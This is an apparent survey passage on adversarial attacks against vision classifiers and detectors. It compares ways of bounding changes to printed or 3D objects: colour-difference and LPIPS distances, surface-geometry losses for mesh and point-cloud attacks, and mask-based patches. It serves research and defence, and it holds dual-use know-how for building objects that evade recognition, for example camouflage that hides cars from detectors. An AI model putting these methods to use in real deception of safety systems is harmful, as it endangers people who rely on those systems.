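The mug passes, although the pattern on its underside is plain to anyone sitting opposite the person who drinks from it. A stricter rule would limit the worst view instead:

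$$\max_{c}\; d\big(R(x';c),\, R(x;c)\big) \le \varepsilon$$

This mug would fail the stricter rule. That rule leaves the attacker less room, and a program can only check the views it draws, so it may miss a narrow range of angles from which the change stands out. A change that stands out in one part of a single picture can be missed too, because an L2 distance counts a colour change of 30 in one pixel out of a hundred the same as a change of 3 in all of them.

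The choice of whose views to sample also matters. Athalye and colleagues describe their distance as the one the classifier perceives, and they use the same views for the attack and the penalty. This makes little difference for a turtle that people and cameras see from all sides, but a large one for a vehicle that a drone photographs from above. A penalty computed from the drone's views would restrict changes to the roof, which pedestrians can't see, and undercount changes to the doors, which the drone photographs only at a slant. A limit on the change people see therefore needs a separate sample of views, taken from where people stand.

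### A finer measure of colour

CIELAB only roughly achieves what the commission intended. The same CIELAB distance looks smaller between two vivid colours than between two greys. In 2001 the commission published a corrected formula, CIEDE2000:

$$\Delta E_{00} = \sqrt{\Big(\frac{\Delta L'}{S_L}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}\Big)^2 + R_T\,\frac{\Delta C'}{S_C}\,\frac{\Delta H'}{S_H}}$$

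The three differences are in lightness, chroma (how vivid a colour is) and hue. The divisors $S$ depend on where the two colours lie in colour space, and $R_T$ is a correction that matters mainly for blues. The full formula has three more weights, which users normally set to 1.

*The CIEDE2000 Color-Difference Formula* (Sharma, Wu and Dalal, 2005) includes pairs of colours for checking software, and two of these pairs show how CIEDE2000 corrects CIELAB distances. Two vivid blues are 2.06 apart in CIELAB and two near-greys are 0.80 apart, but CIEDE2000 gives both pairs a difference of 1.0. For the blues, it divides the chroma difference by 4.76 and the hue difference by 1.92. For the greys, it stretches the green-red axis by half, then divides the chroma difference by only 1.20.

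*Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) gives a rough guide to how people perceive different colour-difference values. They can't see a difference below 1, need to look closely to see one between 1 and 2, and notice one at a glance between 2 and 10. Above 10, they see two different colours.

Zhao and colleagues used this formula directly in an attack on image files. On 1,000 photographs and the Inception v3 classifier, they compared it with a standard attack that minimises the change in red, green and blue (RGB) values. Both attacks succeeded on every photograph. The new attack's changes were a third larger in RGB (an L2 norm of 1.22 against 0.92), but the total perceived colour difference was 41% smaller (67.8 against 114.4). Some of that was bound to happen, since each attack did best on the measure it was minimising.

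Dividing those totals over 299 by 299 pixel images gives a typical difference of 0.23 per pixel for the new attack and 0.38 for the old one. Both are well below the threshold of 1, so most viewers would probably see little difference between the two attacks' images. Zhao and colleagues expect the new attack's advantage to matter mainly when the attacker wants the classifier to be confidently wrong, which takes larger changes. Physical objects also need larger changes, so the choice of colour formula should matter more for a printed mug than for an image file.

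CIEDE2000 is awkward to optimise. Sharma, Wu and colleagues (2004), in *Mathematical Discontinuities in CIEDE2000 Color Difference Computations*, found points where a tiny change of colour makes the result jump. The jump is at most 0.274 for colours less than 5 CIELAB units apart but grows sharply beyond that, so they advise using the formula only for small differences. Gradient-based optimisation relies on similar colours giving similar results, so it is less reliable for an attack that makes large colour changes. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) uses the plain CIELAB distance because CIEDE2000 would add to the computation an attack needs.

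Glossy objects are a further difficulty because the published standard, BSI's *Colorimetry CIEDE2000 colour difference formula*, excludes colours that look like the mirror reflection of a lamp. The formula is therefore not meant for the bright highlight on a glazed mug.

### Comparing patterns instead of pixels

A colour formula compares each pixel with the pixel at the same position in the other picture. It therefore overstates the change when a mug slides 3 mm along a table, because the pixels along the mug's edge switch from enamel to wood. It also leaves out each pixel's surroundings, although speckles that are easy to miss on tweed would be obvious on plain enamel, even if every pixel changed by the same amount.

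LPIPS, short for learned perceptual image patch similarity, compares two pictures by the responses they cause inside an image-recognition network. Such a network processes a picture in layers. At each position, a layer holds a list of numbers, called activations, that respond to features such as edges, textures or parts of objects. Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, compute the distance in three steps:

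1. Run both pictures through the network and record the activations $g_l$ of every layer $l$.
2. At each position, scale the list of activations to length 1, which gives $\hat g_l$. Then divide by $\sqrt{w_l h_l}$, where $w_l$ and $h_l$ are the layer's width and height, so that large layers don't dominate.
3. Join everything into one long list $\phi$ and take the L2 distance between the two lists.

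$$\phi(x) = \left(\frac{\hat g_1(x)}{\sqrt{w_1 h_1}}, \ldots, \frac{\hat g_L(x)}{\sqrt{w_L h_L}}\right) \qquad d(x, x') = \|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|_2$$

The scaling step keeps the pattern of the responses and discards their strength. Suppose a layer has two activations at some position. If the original gives (3, 4) and the altered picture gives (6, 8), both scale to (0.6, 0.8) and the difference is zero. If the altered picture gives (4, 3) instead, that scales to (0.8, 0.6) and the difference is 0.28.

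The usual version of LPIPS, described in *GreedyPixel* (2025), also multiplies each layer's contribution by a weight fitted to human judgements. Laidlaw and colleagues leave these weights out because the distance tracks human judgement well without them. To use LPIPS on a physical object, an attacker would apply it to the renderings instead of the CIELAB distance.

### Training against changes that look small

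A bound that matches what people see should also help defenders. Mądry and colleagues' method trains a network to withstand the worst change within a chosen set. Laidlaw and colleagues defined that set as every picture within a fixed LPIPS distance of the original, and called this perceptual adversarial training.

They tested it on photographs from 100 classes with five kinds of attack that were not used in training. Two add noise, one under an L∞ bound and the other under an L2 bound. One alters the data in a JPEG file, one shifts pixels slightly, and one changes the colours. A picture counts as correct only if the network withstands all five. The last column of the table gives the accuracy against the researchers' own strongest attack, which searches within an LPIPS bound.

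| Training | Unaltered pictures | All five attacks | LPIPS attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Against L∞ changes | 81.7% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Against L2 changes | 75.3% | 12.3% | 0.5% |
| Against LPIPS changes | 72.6% | 32.5% | 2.4% |

Laidlaw and colleagues explain the gain by measuring the same attacks with different distance metrics. Changes that people find about equally visible have widely varying L2 and L∞ norms, depending on the kind of attack. A norm bound loose enough to include a subtle recolouring would also allow very heavy noise, and a network trained against everything within that bound would perform poorly. These attacks have similar LPIPS values, so one moderate LPIPS bound covers them all.

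They also compared their method with training directly on the known attacks, using a second set of small photographs. The best direct method withstood every attack on 21.4% of pictures, while perceptual training reached 27.8% in about a quarter of the time.

These results support LPIPS as a description of what several kinds of subtle attack have in common. They are less encouraging about its use as a defence. The training lowers the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures by 16.5 percentage points, and the network is right only 2.4% of the time against the full set of changes the training was meant to cover. All the tests used image files, so they don't show how well such a network would work on a printed object.

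By 2025 perceptual training was one approach among several. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) lists it among defences against attacks unknown to the defender in advance. Its own method updates a model as new attacks appear. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) trains on many kinds of attack. It finds that training against the fine stripes produced by Gabor filters improved resistance to several other attacks, while training against JPEG changes or wood-grain patterns reduced it.

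*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) replaces a single all-purpose distance with a measure that depends on the classification task. A change that moves a picture towards another class counts for more than an equally large change that does not. The measure is closer to capturing whether people can still recognise an object than whether they notice the change. A defender who only cares whether a stop sign is still recognisable may prefer it, but an attacker could not use it to determine whether passers-by will spot the alteration.

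### Fooling the distance itself

LPIPS is computed by a neural network, so gradient-based attacks can cause errors in it, as they can in a classifier. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, tested this on sets of three pictures, an original and two distorted copies. They kept the 12,227 sets in which every human judge had picked the same copy as closer to the original. They used PGD to alter that copy, by at most about 4/255 of the brightness range, until its LPIPS distance from the original was greater than the other copy's.

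Among the sets where LPIPS initially agreed with the judges, the attack reversed 78% of its rankings when LPIPS used the AlexNet network and 88% when it used VGG. Rankings based on L2 pixel distance changed in only 24% of cases. For the AlexNet version, changing a single pixel was enough to reverse the ranking in 82% of cases.

This is a serious flaw in a similarity measure, but overestimating a change is less dangerous for a bound than underestimating it. Ghildyal and Liu made nearly invisible changes score as large, which would only make the bound forbid something harmless. An attacker trying to evade the bound needs a picture that looks very different but still scores as close.

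Pictures that look different can also score as similar, as Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) show in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*. They built a filter for sexually explicit images that gives each picture the label of its nearest neighbour in a labelled collection. With DreamSim, a learned distance that combines three networks, the filter mislabelled 0.2% of explicit images as harmless. After the images were changed by at most 8/255, it mislabelled 84.0% of them, because they now scored as closest to harmless pictures that they did not resemble. In another test, the researchers started from plain grey and searched for a picture that CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, would score as similar to a given photograph, and the search produced noise.

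Adversarial training can partly fix this. On a test with pictures that differ in features such as pose, shape or number of items, an attack of 4/255 cut DreamSim's agreement with human judges from 96.2% to 0.5%. A version of CLIP that Croce and colleagues had trained to resist attacks fell only from 95.0% to 87.2%. But on small image patches with distortions such as blur and noise, the same version fell from 74.7% to 29.2%, which is worse than guessing between two options. This second result is more relevant to physical objects because those distortions are closer to what an attacker does to a texture.

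An attack that stays within an LPIPS bound does not necessarily find these weak spots. Laidlaw and colleagues asked people which changes they could see, including changes made by their own LPIPS-bounded attacks, and LPIPS distance still tracked the answers closely. This is reassuring for the bounds they tried, but an attacker who set out to exploit the distance might do better.

One precaution is to report measures that the attack did not optimise. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) reports nine, because individual measures can disagree and an optimiser can exploit any one of them. Several of the nine themselves rely on neural networks, so they may share some weaknesses.

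A colour formula has no learned features to exploit, so no pattern of pixels can make a red mug score as close to a white one in CIELAB. For an attack that changes only paint, a cap on the colour difference in each view would usefully supplement an LPIPS bound, because it would reject a boldly repainted mug even if the LPIPS network scored it as nearly unchanged.

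## The case for preserving the shape of the surface

A dent in an enamel mug is almost invisible in flat light but easy to see when a lamp shines from the side. Limiting the change in rendered images restricts such a dent only if the program happens to render the mug with side lighting. Limiting how far vertices move restricts the dent's depth but not the sharpness of its edges. Researchers who reshape objects therefore often constrain the surface itself, with formulas for its smoothness, its curvature and the distances along it.

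The argument for preserving a surface's shape rests on how people see it. Shading depends on which way a surface faces, so people notice a change of angle more easily than a change of position. If the vertices in a mug's wall are 2 mm apart and an attack moves them alternately outwards and inwards by 0.5 mm, the surface between them tilts by about 27 degrees and the wall looks hammered. If the wall instead swells gradually by 3 mm across a width of 60 mm, it tilts by about 6 degrees on average and the mug just looks slightly rounder. The swelling moves the surface six times as far, so any limit on vertex positions that rules out the hammered wall also rules out the swelling.

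Attackers also have practical reasons to keep a surface regular. Miao, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Isometric 3D Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, point out that a mesh that passes through itself may be impossible to print, that scanners misread jagged surfaces, and that defenders can filter stray points out of a scan.

### How far apart two surfaces are

Chamfer distance measures how far one surface lies from another without tracking which point moved where. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud*, sample a set of points $S_1$ from the original and $S_2$ from the altered surface. If $d(p, S)$ is the distance from a point $p$ to the nearest point in $S$, the Chamfer distance is

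$$\frac{1}{|S_1|}\sum_{p \in S_1} d(p, S_2)^2 \;+\; \frac{1}{|S_2|}\sum_{p \in S_2} d(p, S_1)^2$$

The Chamfer distance averages the squared distance from each point on the original surface to the nearest point on the altered one, then does the same in the other direction. It suits scanners, which return a different set of points each time.

A large part of the surface can't move far without raising the Chamfer distance, but a single spike hardly affects the average. Suppose 1,000 points are spaced 2 mm apart on a flat wall. Pulling one out by 10 mm adds about 0.10 mm² to the distance. Pushing the whole wall back by 0.3 mm adds 0.18 mm², although nobody would notice. Points can also slide along the surface with almost no effect on the distance. When a ball turns on the spot, its Chamfer distance from the original stays near zero even though nearly all its points have moved.

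### Whether neighbouring points move together

Xiao and colleagues penalise differences between the displacements of neighbouring vertices. If $\Delta v_i$ is the displacement of vertex $i$ and $N(i)$ the set of vertices joined to it, their loss is

$$\sum_i \sum_{q \in N(i)} \|\Delta v_i - \Delta v_q\|_2^2$$

The loss measures roughness rather than distance. If the whole mesh moves 10 mm, the loss is 0, because every vertex moves the same way. If one vertex moves 1 mm while its six neighbours stay still, the loss is 12 mm², because the formula counts each of the six pairs from both ends. The loss also penalises rotation, even when the shape stays the same. If a mug turns by 10 degrees, every 5 mm edge at right angles to the axis adds about 1.5 mm².

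Zhang, Chen and colleagues use a different smoothness loss, which compares each vertex of the altered mesh with the average position of its neighbours:

$$\sum_i \Big\|v'_i - \frac{1}{|N(i)|}\sum_{q \in N(i)} v'_q\Big\|_2^2$$

This formula does not include the original mesh. A mug's rim and the joints of its handle add to the loss before any attack begins, so the optimiser can lower the loss by rounding them off. Shrinking the whole mug to half its size would cut the loss to a quarter. In *Generating Band-Limited Adversarial Surfaces Using Neural Networks*, a student project at the Technion in Israel, Ben-Shlomo and Men (2021) stress that the displacement should be smooth, rather than the surface itself, because smoothing the surface removes detail that belongs there.

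Edge-length losses usually add up the squared lengths of all the edges. If a vertex has six edges of 2 mm and an attack pulls it straight out by 10 mm, their sum rises from 24 to 624 mm². This discourages stray vertices but again rewards shrinking, and it misses a fold that leaves every edge as long as before. Zhang, Chen and colleagues also list an edge-length loss, but their formula measures the angle $\theta$ between the two triangles that share an edge:

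$$\sum_{\text{edges}} (\cos\theta + 1)^2$$

Two triangles that lie flat meet at an angle of 180 degrees and have a penalty of 0. A right-angled crease has a penalty of 1, and two triangles folded shut have a penalty of 4. This version penalizes sharp folds regardless of edge length, while a gradual bend spread over many edges adds very little.

### Curvature and lengths along the surface

A sheet of paper bends easily but hardly stretches, so a line drawn on it keeps its length however someone rolls the sheet. Mathematicians call a mapping between surfaces isometric if it preserves the length of every curve. Miao and colleagues want the altered object to be nearly isometric to the original. In their definition, two surfaces are ε-isometric if a smooth one-to-one mapping takes every small curve $C$ to a curve $\tilde C$ whose length $s$ satisfies

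$$(1-n\varepsilon)\,s(C) < s(\tilde C) < (1+n\varepsilon)\,s(C)$$

for some constant $n$. No program can check every curve, so they compare Gaussian curvature instead. This is the product of a surface's strongest and weakest bending at a point. It is zero on a flat sheet and also on a tube, which bends in only one direction. It is positive on a ball and negative on a saddle.

On a mesh, they compute it from the angles $\theta_i$ that meet at a vertex and the area $A$ around it:

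$$K(v) = \frac{2\pi - \sum_i \theta_i(v)}{A(v)}$$

When six angles of 60 degrees meet at a vertex, they add up to 360 degrees, so the curvature $K$ is zero. At the corner of a box, three right angles meet and fall 90 degrees short of 360, so the curvature is positive. The loss is the squared change in $K$ from before the attack to after it, averaged over all vertices. It rises sharply when the attack creates a point, a pit or a ripple.

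The loss compares Gaussian curvature, so it is zero for any bend that doesn't stretch the surface. For example, a flat label has the same Gaussian curvature after it is rolled into a tube. A domed lid pressed inside out also keeps its Gaussian curvature and its lengths, even though the change is easy to see.

Miao and colleagues state a theorem that two surfaces are ε-isometric if the curvature at every point changes by less than ε. The theorem gives less assurance than it seems to. A flat rubber sheet stretched to twice its length has zero curvature before and after, so it meets the theorem's condition for any ε, although lines along it have doubled in length. The definition of ε-isometric technically allows this because $n$ can be as large as necessary, but then it no longer limits stretching. The proof treats curvature as constant near each point and compares points at equal distances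 from a centre, which assumes that the mapping already preserves those distances. Gauss's classical theorem shows the converse, that preserving lengths preserves curvature.

The curvature loss still detects new bumps well, but something else has to prevent stretching. Miao and colleagues add a smoothness loss and an edge-length loss, mainly to stop the surface from passing through itself. Weakening the smoothness loss made the objects uneven in places and caused slight self-intersections, while weakening the edge-length loss caused large areas to intersect.

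### Allowing only broad deformations

A stricter approach leaves the attacker no way to make a rough change. Ben-Shlomo and Men describe a method that Mariani and colleagues published in 2020, which writes the altered shape as

$$X' = X + \Phi v$$

$X$ lists the original vertex positions. Each column of $\Phi$ is a pattern that assigns one number to every vertex, and $v$ gives how far to move the surface along each pattern in each of three directions. The patterns are the first $k$ eigenvectors of the mesh's Laplacian, an operator that compares each point with its surroundings. They resemble a drumhead's vibration patterns. The first is constant, so it moves the whole object. The next few vary gradually from one end to the other, and later ones vary over shorter distances.

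An unrestricted attack on a mesh of 5,000 vertices sets 15,000 numbers, but an attack with $k = 30$ sets only 90. None of the permitted combinations contains a lone spike. If $k$ is very small, the attack may fail to change the label, and a large $k$ allows fine ripples again.

The entries of $v$ can be as large as the attacker likes, so $\Phi$ controls the kind of deformation but not its size. The method therefore also penalises changes in the distances between neighbouring points:

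$$\sum_i \sum_{j \in N(i)} \big(\|X_i - X_j\| - \|X'_i - X'_j\|\big)^2$$

A penalty on changes in the distance between neighbouring points is zero when the whole object is moved or turned. It stays small when the object is bent gently, because those distances barely change.

Ben-Shlomo and Men trained a network to produce such deformations for 3D scans of ten people in ten poses. A second version of the network, which could move each vertex freely, produced unnatural-looking bodies. This comparison favours restricting the deformations, but it is weak evidence about attacks because their best runs fooled the classifier mostly on scans used for training.

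### Reshaping objects for a camera

Xiao and colleagues tested how much an attacker can achieve by changing shape alone. They took models from seven classes, including aeroplanes, chairs and bottles, and gave each a uniform colour so that the classifier could use only shape and shading. For every class, they sampled 72 combinations of camera and lighting under which the unaltered object was classified correctly. They then tried to make the classifier mistake the object for each of the other six classes, using their displacement loss as a penalty.

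At these fixed views, the attack produced the intended label in 98.6% to 100% of cases, depending on the classifier and how hard the target was. On unseen views, it did so in 28% to 79% of cases. Viewers nearly always chose the right label for the altered objects.

The published figures give limited information about how close the objects are to the originals. The table of results lists an average "distance" of 0.00018 for one classifier and 0.00012 for the other, but these are values of the displacement loss, which is low when neighbouring vertices move alike. An object moved 10 mm as a whole would score zero.

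Xiao and colleagues never printed their finished meshes, but they rendered them in Mitsuba, a program that imitates real light more closely than the renderer used in the attack. With the same camera and lighting, the classifiers still gave a wrong label about 60% of the time, but seldom the one the attacker wanted. In individual demonstrations, the researchers first estimated an unknown camera and lighting, then optimised the mesh to withstand small errors in that estimate. A classifier then labelled a Mitsuba render of one altered airliner as a hammerhead shark.

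### Reshaping objects for a scanner

Many 3D classifiers take a point cloud instead of an image. Early attacks on them moved the points directly. To make a real object, the attacker then had to rebuild a surface through the moved points. This turned tiny shifts into a visibly rough mesh and removed most of the attack's effect. Zhang, Chen and colleagues report that two such attacks fooled PointNet, a widely used classifier, in only 14.8% and 19.7% of cases after this step.

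Mesh Attack moves the vertices of the mesh and computes the sampled points from them. Each point inside a triangle is a weighted average of its three corners, so the gradient with respect to the point passes back to the vertices. The objective includes Chamfer distance and two losses that penalize uneven and creased surfaces, and the algorithm also caps how far each vertex can move. Mesh Attack produced the chosen wrong label in 90.2% of cases against PointNet, 98.0% against PointNet++ and 59.4% against DGCNN.

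The cap strongly affected the success rate. The table gives results for PointNet on models scaled to a standard size.

| Largest displacement of a vertex | Intended label |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5.5% |
| 0.04 | 23.8% |
| 0.06 | 54.4% |
| 0.08 | 74.1% |
| 0.10 | 85.4% |

Zhang, Chen and colleagues compare the objects at the tightest cap to everyday things with slight wear, but the attack rarely worked at that cap. At caps above the range in the table, vertices began to fly off despite the smoothness losses.

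The success rate was also higher on coarser meshes, at 96.3% with 2,000 triangles and 46.7% with 32,000. The finer meshes also deformed in unexpected ways. Dropping the Chamfer term raised success from 85.4% to 96.6%, but dropping the smoothness term lowered it to 74.7%. A smoothness term may therefore both restrict the optimiser and help it find an attack. The researchers printed and scanned 15 objects that had already worked in simulation, and 12 still fooled PointNet.

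Miao and colleagues replaced the Chamfer term with the curvature loss. Against PointNet, their attack succeeded in 98.5% of cases, compared with 88.1% in their own run of Mesh Attack. Its average curvature difference was twelve times smaller (0.0004 against 0.0048), as expected, since their attack minimises this quantity and Mesh Attack does not. The Chamfer distance, a fairer comparison, also fell from 0.0054 to 0.0031.

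An older attack in the same tests shows why Chamfer distance is not enough on its own. Against PointNet++, it had the lowest Chamfer distance (0.0027, compared with 0.0040 for the ε-isometric attack), but its curvature difference was thirty times larger. Miao and colleagues describe its surfaces as covered in dense, irregular deformations.

For their printing test, they also changed how they prepared the attack for different conditions. Expectation over transformation averages over random rotations and other changes, whereas their method, MaxOT, searches for a varied set of the most harmful changes and optimises against those. They printed and scanned 50 objects made with each method.

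| | Simulated, PointNet | Printed and scanned, PointNet |
|---|---|---|
| Expectation over transformation | 76.2% | 72.4% |
| MaxOT | 82.5% | 80.1% |

The small drop after printing is good evidence that smooth deformations survive manufacture. But both sets used the curvature loss, so the test doesn't show how much of this is due to the loss. Fifty objects counted once each could not give 80.1%, so the figures presumably average several samples of points from each scan.

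### Hiding changes where the surface is complicated

Lou, Jia and colleagues argue in *Hide in Thicket* that an attacker need not preserve the original shape exactly, as long as the changes fall where the surface is already complicated. Their reasoning is that people know the wall of a mug should be smooth, but few could describe the exact folds of a curtain. They present this as an intuition and did not test it on viewers.

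Their 2024 method, HiT-ADV, gives every point two scores. One estimates how much the point contributes to the correct label, and the other is the standard deviation of the curvature around it. The algorithm adds the two scores and picks the points that rank highest in different parts of the object as centres. It then moves each centre $c_i$ by $\delta_i$ and every other point $p$ by a weighted average of these displacements:

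$$p' = p + \frac{\sum_i \delta_i\, G_i(p)}{\sum_i G_i(p)}, \qquad G_i(p) = e^{-\|c_i - p\|^2 / 2\sigma_i^2}$$

Nearby points have similar weights, so they move almost together, and no point can move further than the largest $\delta_i$. The width $\sigma_i$ controls how far a centre's influence spreads. One penalty keeps the displacements small and the widths large, because narrow ones would create steep steps. A second penalty matches the widths to the complexity of the surface, and the third is the Chamfer distance.

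Lou and colleagues tuned ten attacks so that each fooled the classifier at least 96% of the time, then compared the altered shapes. The next table compares some of their PointNet results with those of Miao and colleagues. Lower values mean a smaller change or a more regular surface, and the scales differ between rows.

| Measure | Mesh Attack | ε-isometric | HiT-ADV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamfer distance (Miao and colleagues) | 0.0054 | 0.0031 | – |
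| Gaussian curvature difference (Miao and colleagues) | 0.0048 | 0.0004 | – |
| Difference in local curvature variation (Lou and colleagues) | 2.22 | 2.25 | 0.47 |
| Distance between neighbouring points, × 1,000 (Lou and colleagues) | 0.797 | 0.795 | 0.745 |

The ε-isometric attack does far better than Mesh Attack on Gaussian curvature and equally well on curvature variation. HiT-ADV's advantage is largest on the measure used to choose where it makes changes. Part of the disagreement may arise because Lou and colleagues ran the ε-isometric attack, which was designed for meshes, on point clouds. But the disagreement also shows that "geometrically close" has no agreed meaning, and each group's attack looks best on the measure that group chose.

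The two groups also got conflicting results with a filter that deletes points far from their neighbours. Miao and colleagues found that Mesh Attack and the ε-isometric attack still worked 90% and 85% of the time after this filter. Lou and colleagues found rates of 18% and 20%, compared with 88% for HiT-ADV. They also printed some of their objects and showed that scans of them fooled a classifier, but gave no success rate.

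### Changing shape and colour together

In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tried to make one object produce a chosen wrong label from many viewpoints and in classifiers the attacker has never seen. Their method, TT3D, builds a 3D model from a few photographs, with a neural network that stores the object's colours. The attack adjusts that network instead of each vertex's colour separately, which tends to produce coherent patterns rather than speckle. It also moves the vertices. The penalty combines the squared difference between rendered images, Chamfer distance, a smoothness loss and an edge-length loss.

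Changing an object's shape has mattered less than changing its colour. Huang and colleagues found that reshaping an object without recolouring it hardly ever produced the attacker's chosen label if the object also had to look natural. Xiao and colleagues had succeeded almost every time with shape alone, but against a known classifier, mostly from a single view, and with only seven possible labels. When TT3D altered both shape and colour, an attack computed on the classifier ResNet-101 fooled another, DenseNet-121, in 89.1% of views, compared with 73.0% for colour alone. For most other classifiers the gain was between one and six percentage points, and against ResNet-101 itself the rate fell slightly.

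They printed 20 objects and filmed each one on three backgrounds while walking slowly around it. The classifier gave the chosen label in 76% to 92% of the frames. Rendered images of the objects had an average LPIPS distance of 0.115 from the originals, compared with 0.029 for the reconstruction before any attack and 0.191 for an older method. The older method's distance is easy to beat because Huang and colleagues placed no limit on how far it could change the colours.

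More recent work replaces the mesh. In 3D Gaussian splatting, an object is a cloud of soft, coloured blobs, and each blob has 14 numbers: three for position, three for size, four for rotation, three for colour and one for opacity. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *3DGAA*, optimise all 14 to hide cars from object detectors. Their shape penalty averages, over the $N$ blobs,

$$\|p_j - p_{j,0}\|_2^2 + \|s_j - s_{j,0}\|_2^2 + \|q_j \otimes q_{j,0}^{-1}\|_2^2$$

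where $p$ is position, $s$ size and $q$ rotation, and the subscript 0 marks the original. This is closer to a bound on the object's own measurements than to a smoothness loss, because it doesn't compare neighbours. A separate filter deletes isolated blobs and evens out the sizes of the rest. The rotation term does not work as written. It multiplies two quaternions of length 1, and their product always has length 1, so the cost is the same however far a blob turns.

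In simulation, the detectors' average precision fell from 87.2% to 7.4% when the attack changed everything, to 8.0% when it changed only position, size and rotation, and to 13.6% when it changed only colour and opacity. The 8.0% figure doesn't isolate shape as well as a uniformly coloured mesh does, because moving a blob also moves its colour.

Adding the penalty made almost no difference to appearance, changing LPIPS only from 0.5516 to 0.5503. Both values are very high, and the same tests gave TT3D an LPIPS of 0.54, several times what Huang and colleagues had measured. The tests may have compared poorly matched pictures, in which case these values are a poor measure of closeness to the original. Fifty volunteers also rated how natural the cars looked on a scale from 1 to 10, giving averages of 7.9 for the fully altered cars, 7.1 for the recoloured ones and 9.6 for ordinary ones. They were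 judging whether the paint looked normal, so their ratings measure naturalness, not similarity to a particular original.

For the physical test, Zhang, Wang and colleagues applied printed wraps to the same rigid model car without changing its shape. Average precision fell from 84–96% to 18–36%, depending on the detector, compared with 76–88% for random patterns. This is strong evidence that their textures work, but it doesn't test their shape constraint. The 2026 robot attacks *Tex3D* and *UniTexture* also recolour objects without changing their shape.

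### A smooth change can still be large

A mug starts to look like a bowl if its wall is gradually lowered to half its height and its rim is widened. No vertex moves very differently from its neighbours, no crease appears, and a handful of broad patterns can describe the whole deformation. A regular deformation therefore doesn't necessarily keep an object perceptually close to the original. Regularity mainly contributes to naturalness, because it makes the result look like something a person might have manufactured.

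Supporters of geometric constraints reply that no serious method relies on only one term. The 10 mm spike on a flat wall adds only 0.10 mm² to the Chamfer distance, but with six neighbours that do not move, it adds 1,200 mm² to the displacement loss of Xiao and colleagues. The half-height mug has a low smoothness loss per vertex, but its surface lies centimetres from the original, so its Chamfer distance is hundreds of square millimetres. Each term covers a change that another misses. Ablations also support using several terms. When Lou and colleagues removed each of their three terms in turn, all three of their measures got worse every time. Zhang, Chen and colleagues show rougher meshes whenever a term is missing.

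This reply is sound but incomplete, because a weighted sum of penalties sets no hard limit on bending, and the amount it tolerates depends on weights that researchers set by hand. TT3D uses a weight of 3,000 for Chamfer distance and 0.001 for smoothness, numbers that are meaningful only in relation to the units and the mesh. Mesh Attack avoids part of this problem by capping how far each vertex can move, regardless of the penalties. The most defensible version of the geometric approach would do the same, using a cap to keep the surface near the original and smoothness terms to favor the permitted shapes that look undamaged.

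Researchers still have to guess where to set such a cap. Zhang, Chen and colleagues note that 3D research has no measure of similarity that matches human judgement, for either meshes or point clouds. The mug's 3 mm swelling probably looks harmless and its 0.5 mm ripples probably don't, but to turn that into a bound, researchers would have to show people objects with different amounts of swelling and rippling and record when they notice the change.

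## The case for requiring plausibility instead of closeness

A driver passing a stop sign has no unaltered copy to compare it with, and will notice an attack only if the sign looks wrong for a stop sign on that road. An attacker who wants to avoid suspicion therefore needs an object that looks ordinary in its setting, no matter how much it differs from the original.

Requiring plausibility replaces the condition $d(x',x) \le \varepsilon$ in the attacker's problem with $x' \in \mathcal{N}$, where $\mathcal{N}$ is the set of objects that look ordinary in that setting. The new condition does not involve the original $x$. Nobody can write a formula for $\mathcal{N}$, so researchers instead limit something they can control: which part of the object changes, what style the pattern has, or what a generative model can produce.

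*Accessorize to a Crime* (Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2016) gives two reasons to study attacks that people overlook, using face recognition as its example. Such an attack survives a casual inspection, and the attacker can plausibly blame the system for the error. Heavy make-up can also defeat face recognition, but it draws attention to the wearer.

A physical attack may also be unable to meet a tight bound. When Sharif and colleagues let an attack alter a whole face in an image file, it changed each pixel by 1.7 on average, whereas printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that the change must be large enough for the camera to register.

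### Limiting the part that changes

The simplest substitute for a distance bound is a mask, a map $m$ that holds a 1 for each pixel the attacker may change and a 0 for every other pixel. If $x$ is the original image and $\delta$ the attacker's pattern, the altered image is

$$x' = m \odot \delta + (1-m) \odot x$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The optimisation adjusts only $\delta$. Pixels outside the mask keep their values by construction, so the algorithm can't break the limit and needs no projection to enforce it. Inside the mask, any valid colour will do.

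Requiring plausibility permits much larger changes than the usual bounds. Suppose a mask covers 6.5% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, or about 3,260 pixels. If every colour value inside it changes by half its range, the L2 norm of the change is about 49. An L∞ bound of 8/255 on the whole image allows an L2 norm of at most 12.2.

Brown, Mané and colleagues at Google showed how far a mask alone can go in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). They looked for one printed pattern $p$ that would make a classifier give a chosen label $y_t$ in almost any scene:

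$$\max_p \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P(y_t \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

Here $A$ applies a random rotation and rescaling $t$ to the pattern, then pastes it into the scene $x$ at a random position $l$. In the best-known demonstration, a classifier correctly labelled a banana on a table with 97% confidence. When a sticker of the pattern was placed beside the banana, the classifier labelled the scene a toaster with 99% confidence. The banana was unchanged, so any distance measured on it would be zero, but the sticker was a swirl of bright colours that anyone at the table would notice. Confining the change to a mask keeps the rest of the scene recognisable but doesn't make the patch look ordinary.

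Sharif and colleagues chose a mask that people already expect to see on a face: the front of a pair of glasses. Their printed frames covered about 6.5% of the face image, much like real frames. To impersonate a target $y_t$, they looked for the colours $r$ that minimise

$$\sum_{x \in X} J(\theta, x + r, y_t) + 0.15\,\mathrm{TV}(r) + 0.25\,\mathrm{NPS}(r)$$

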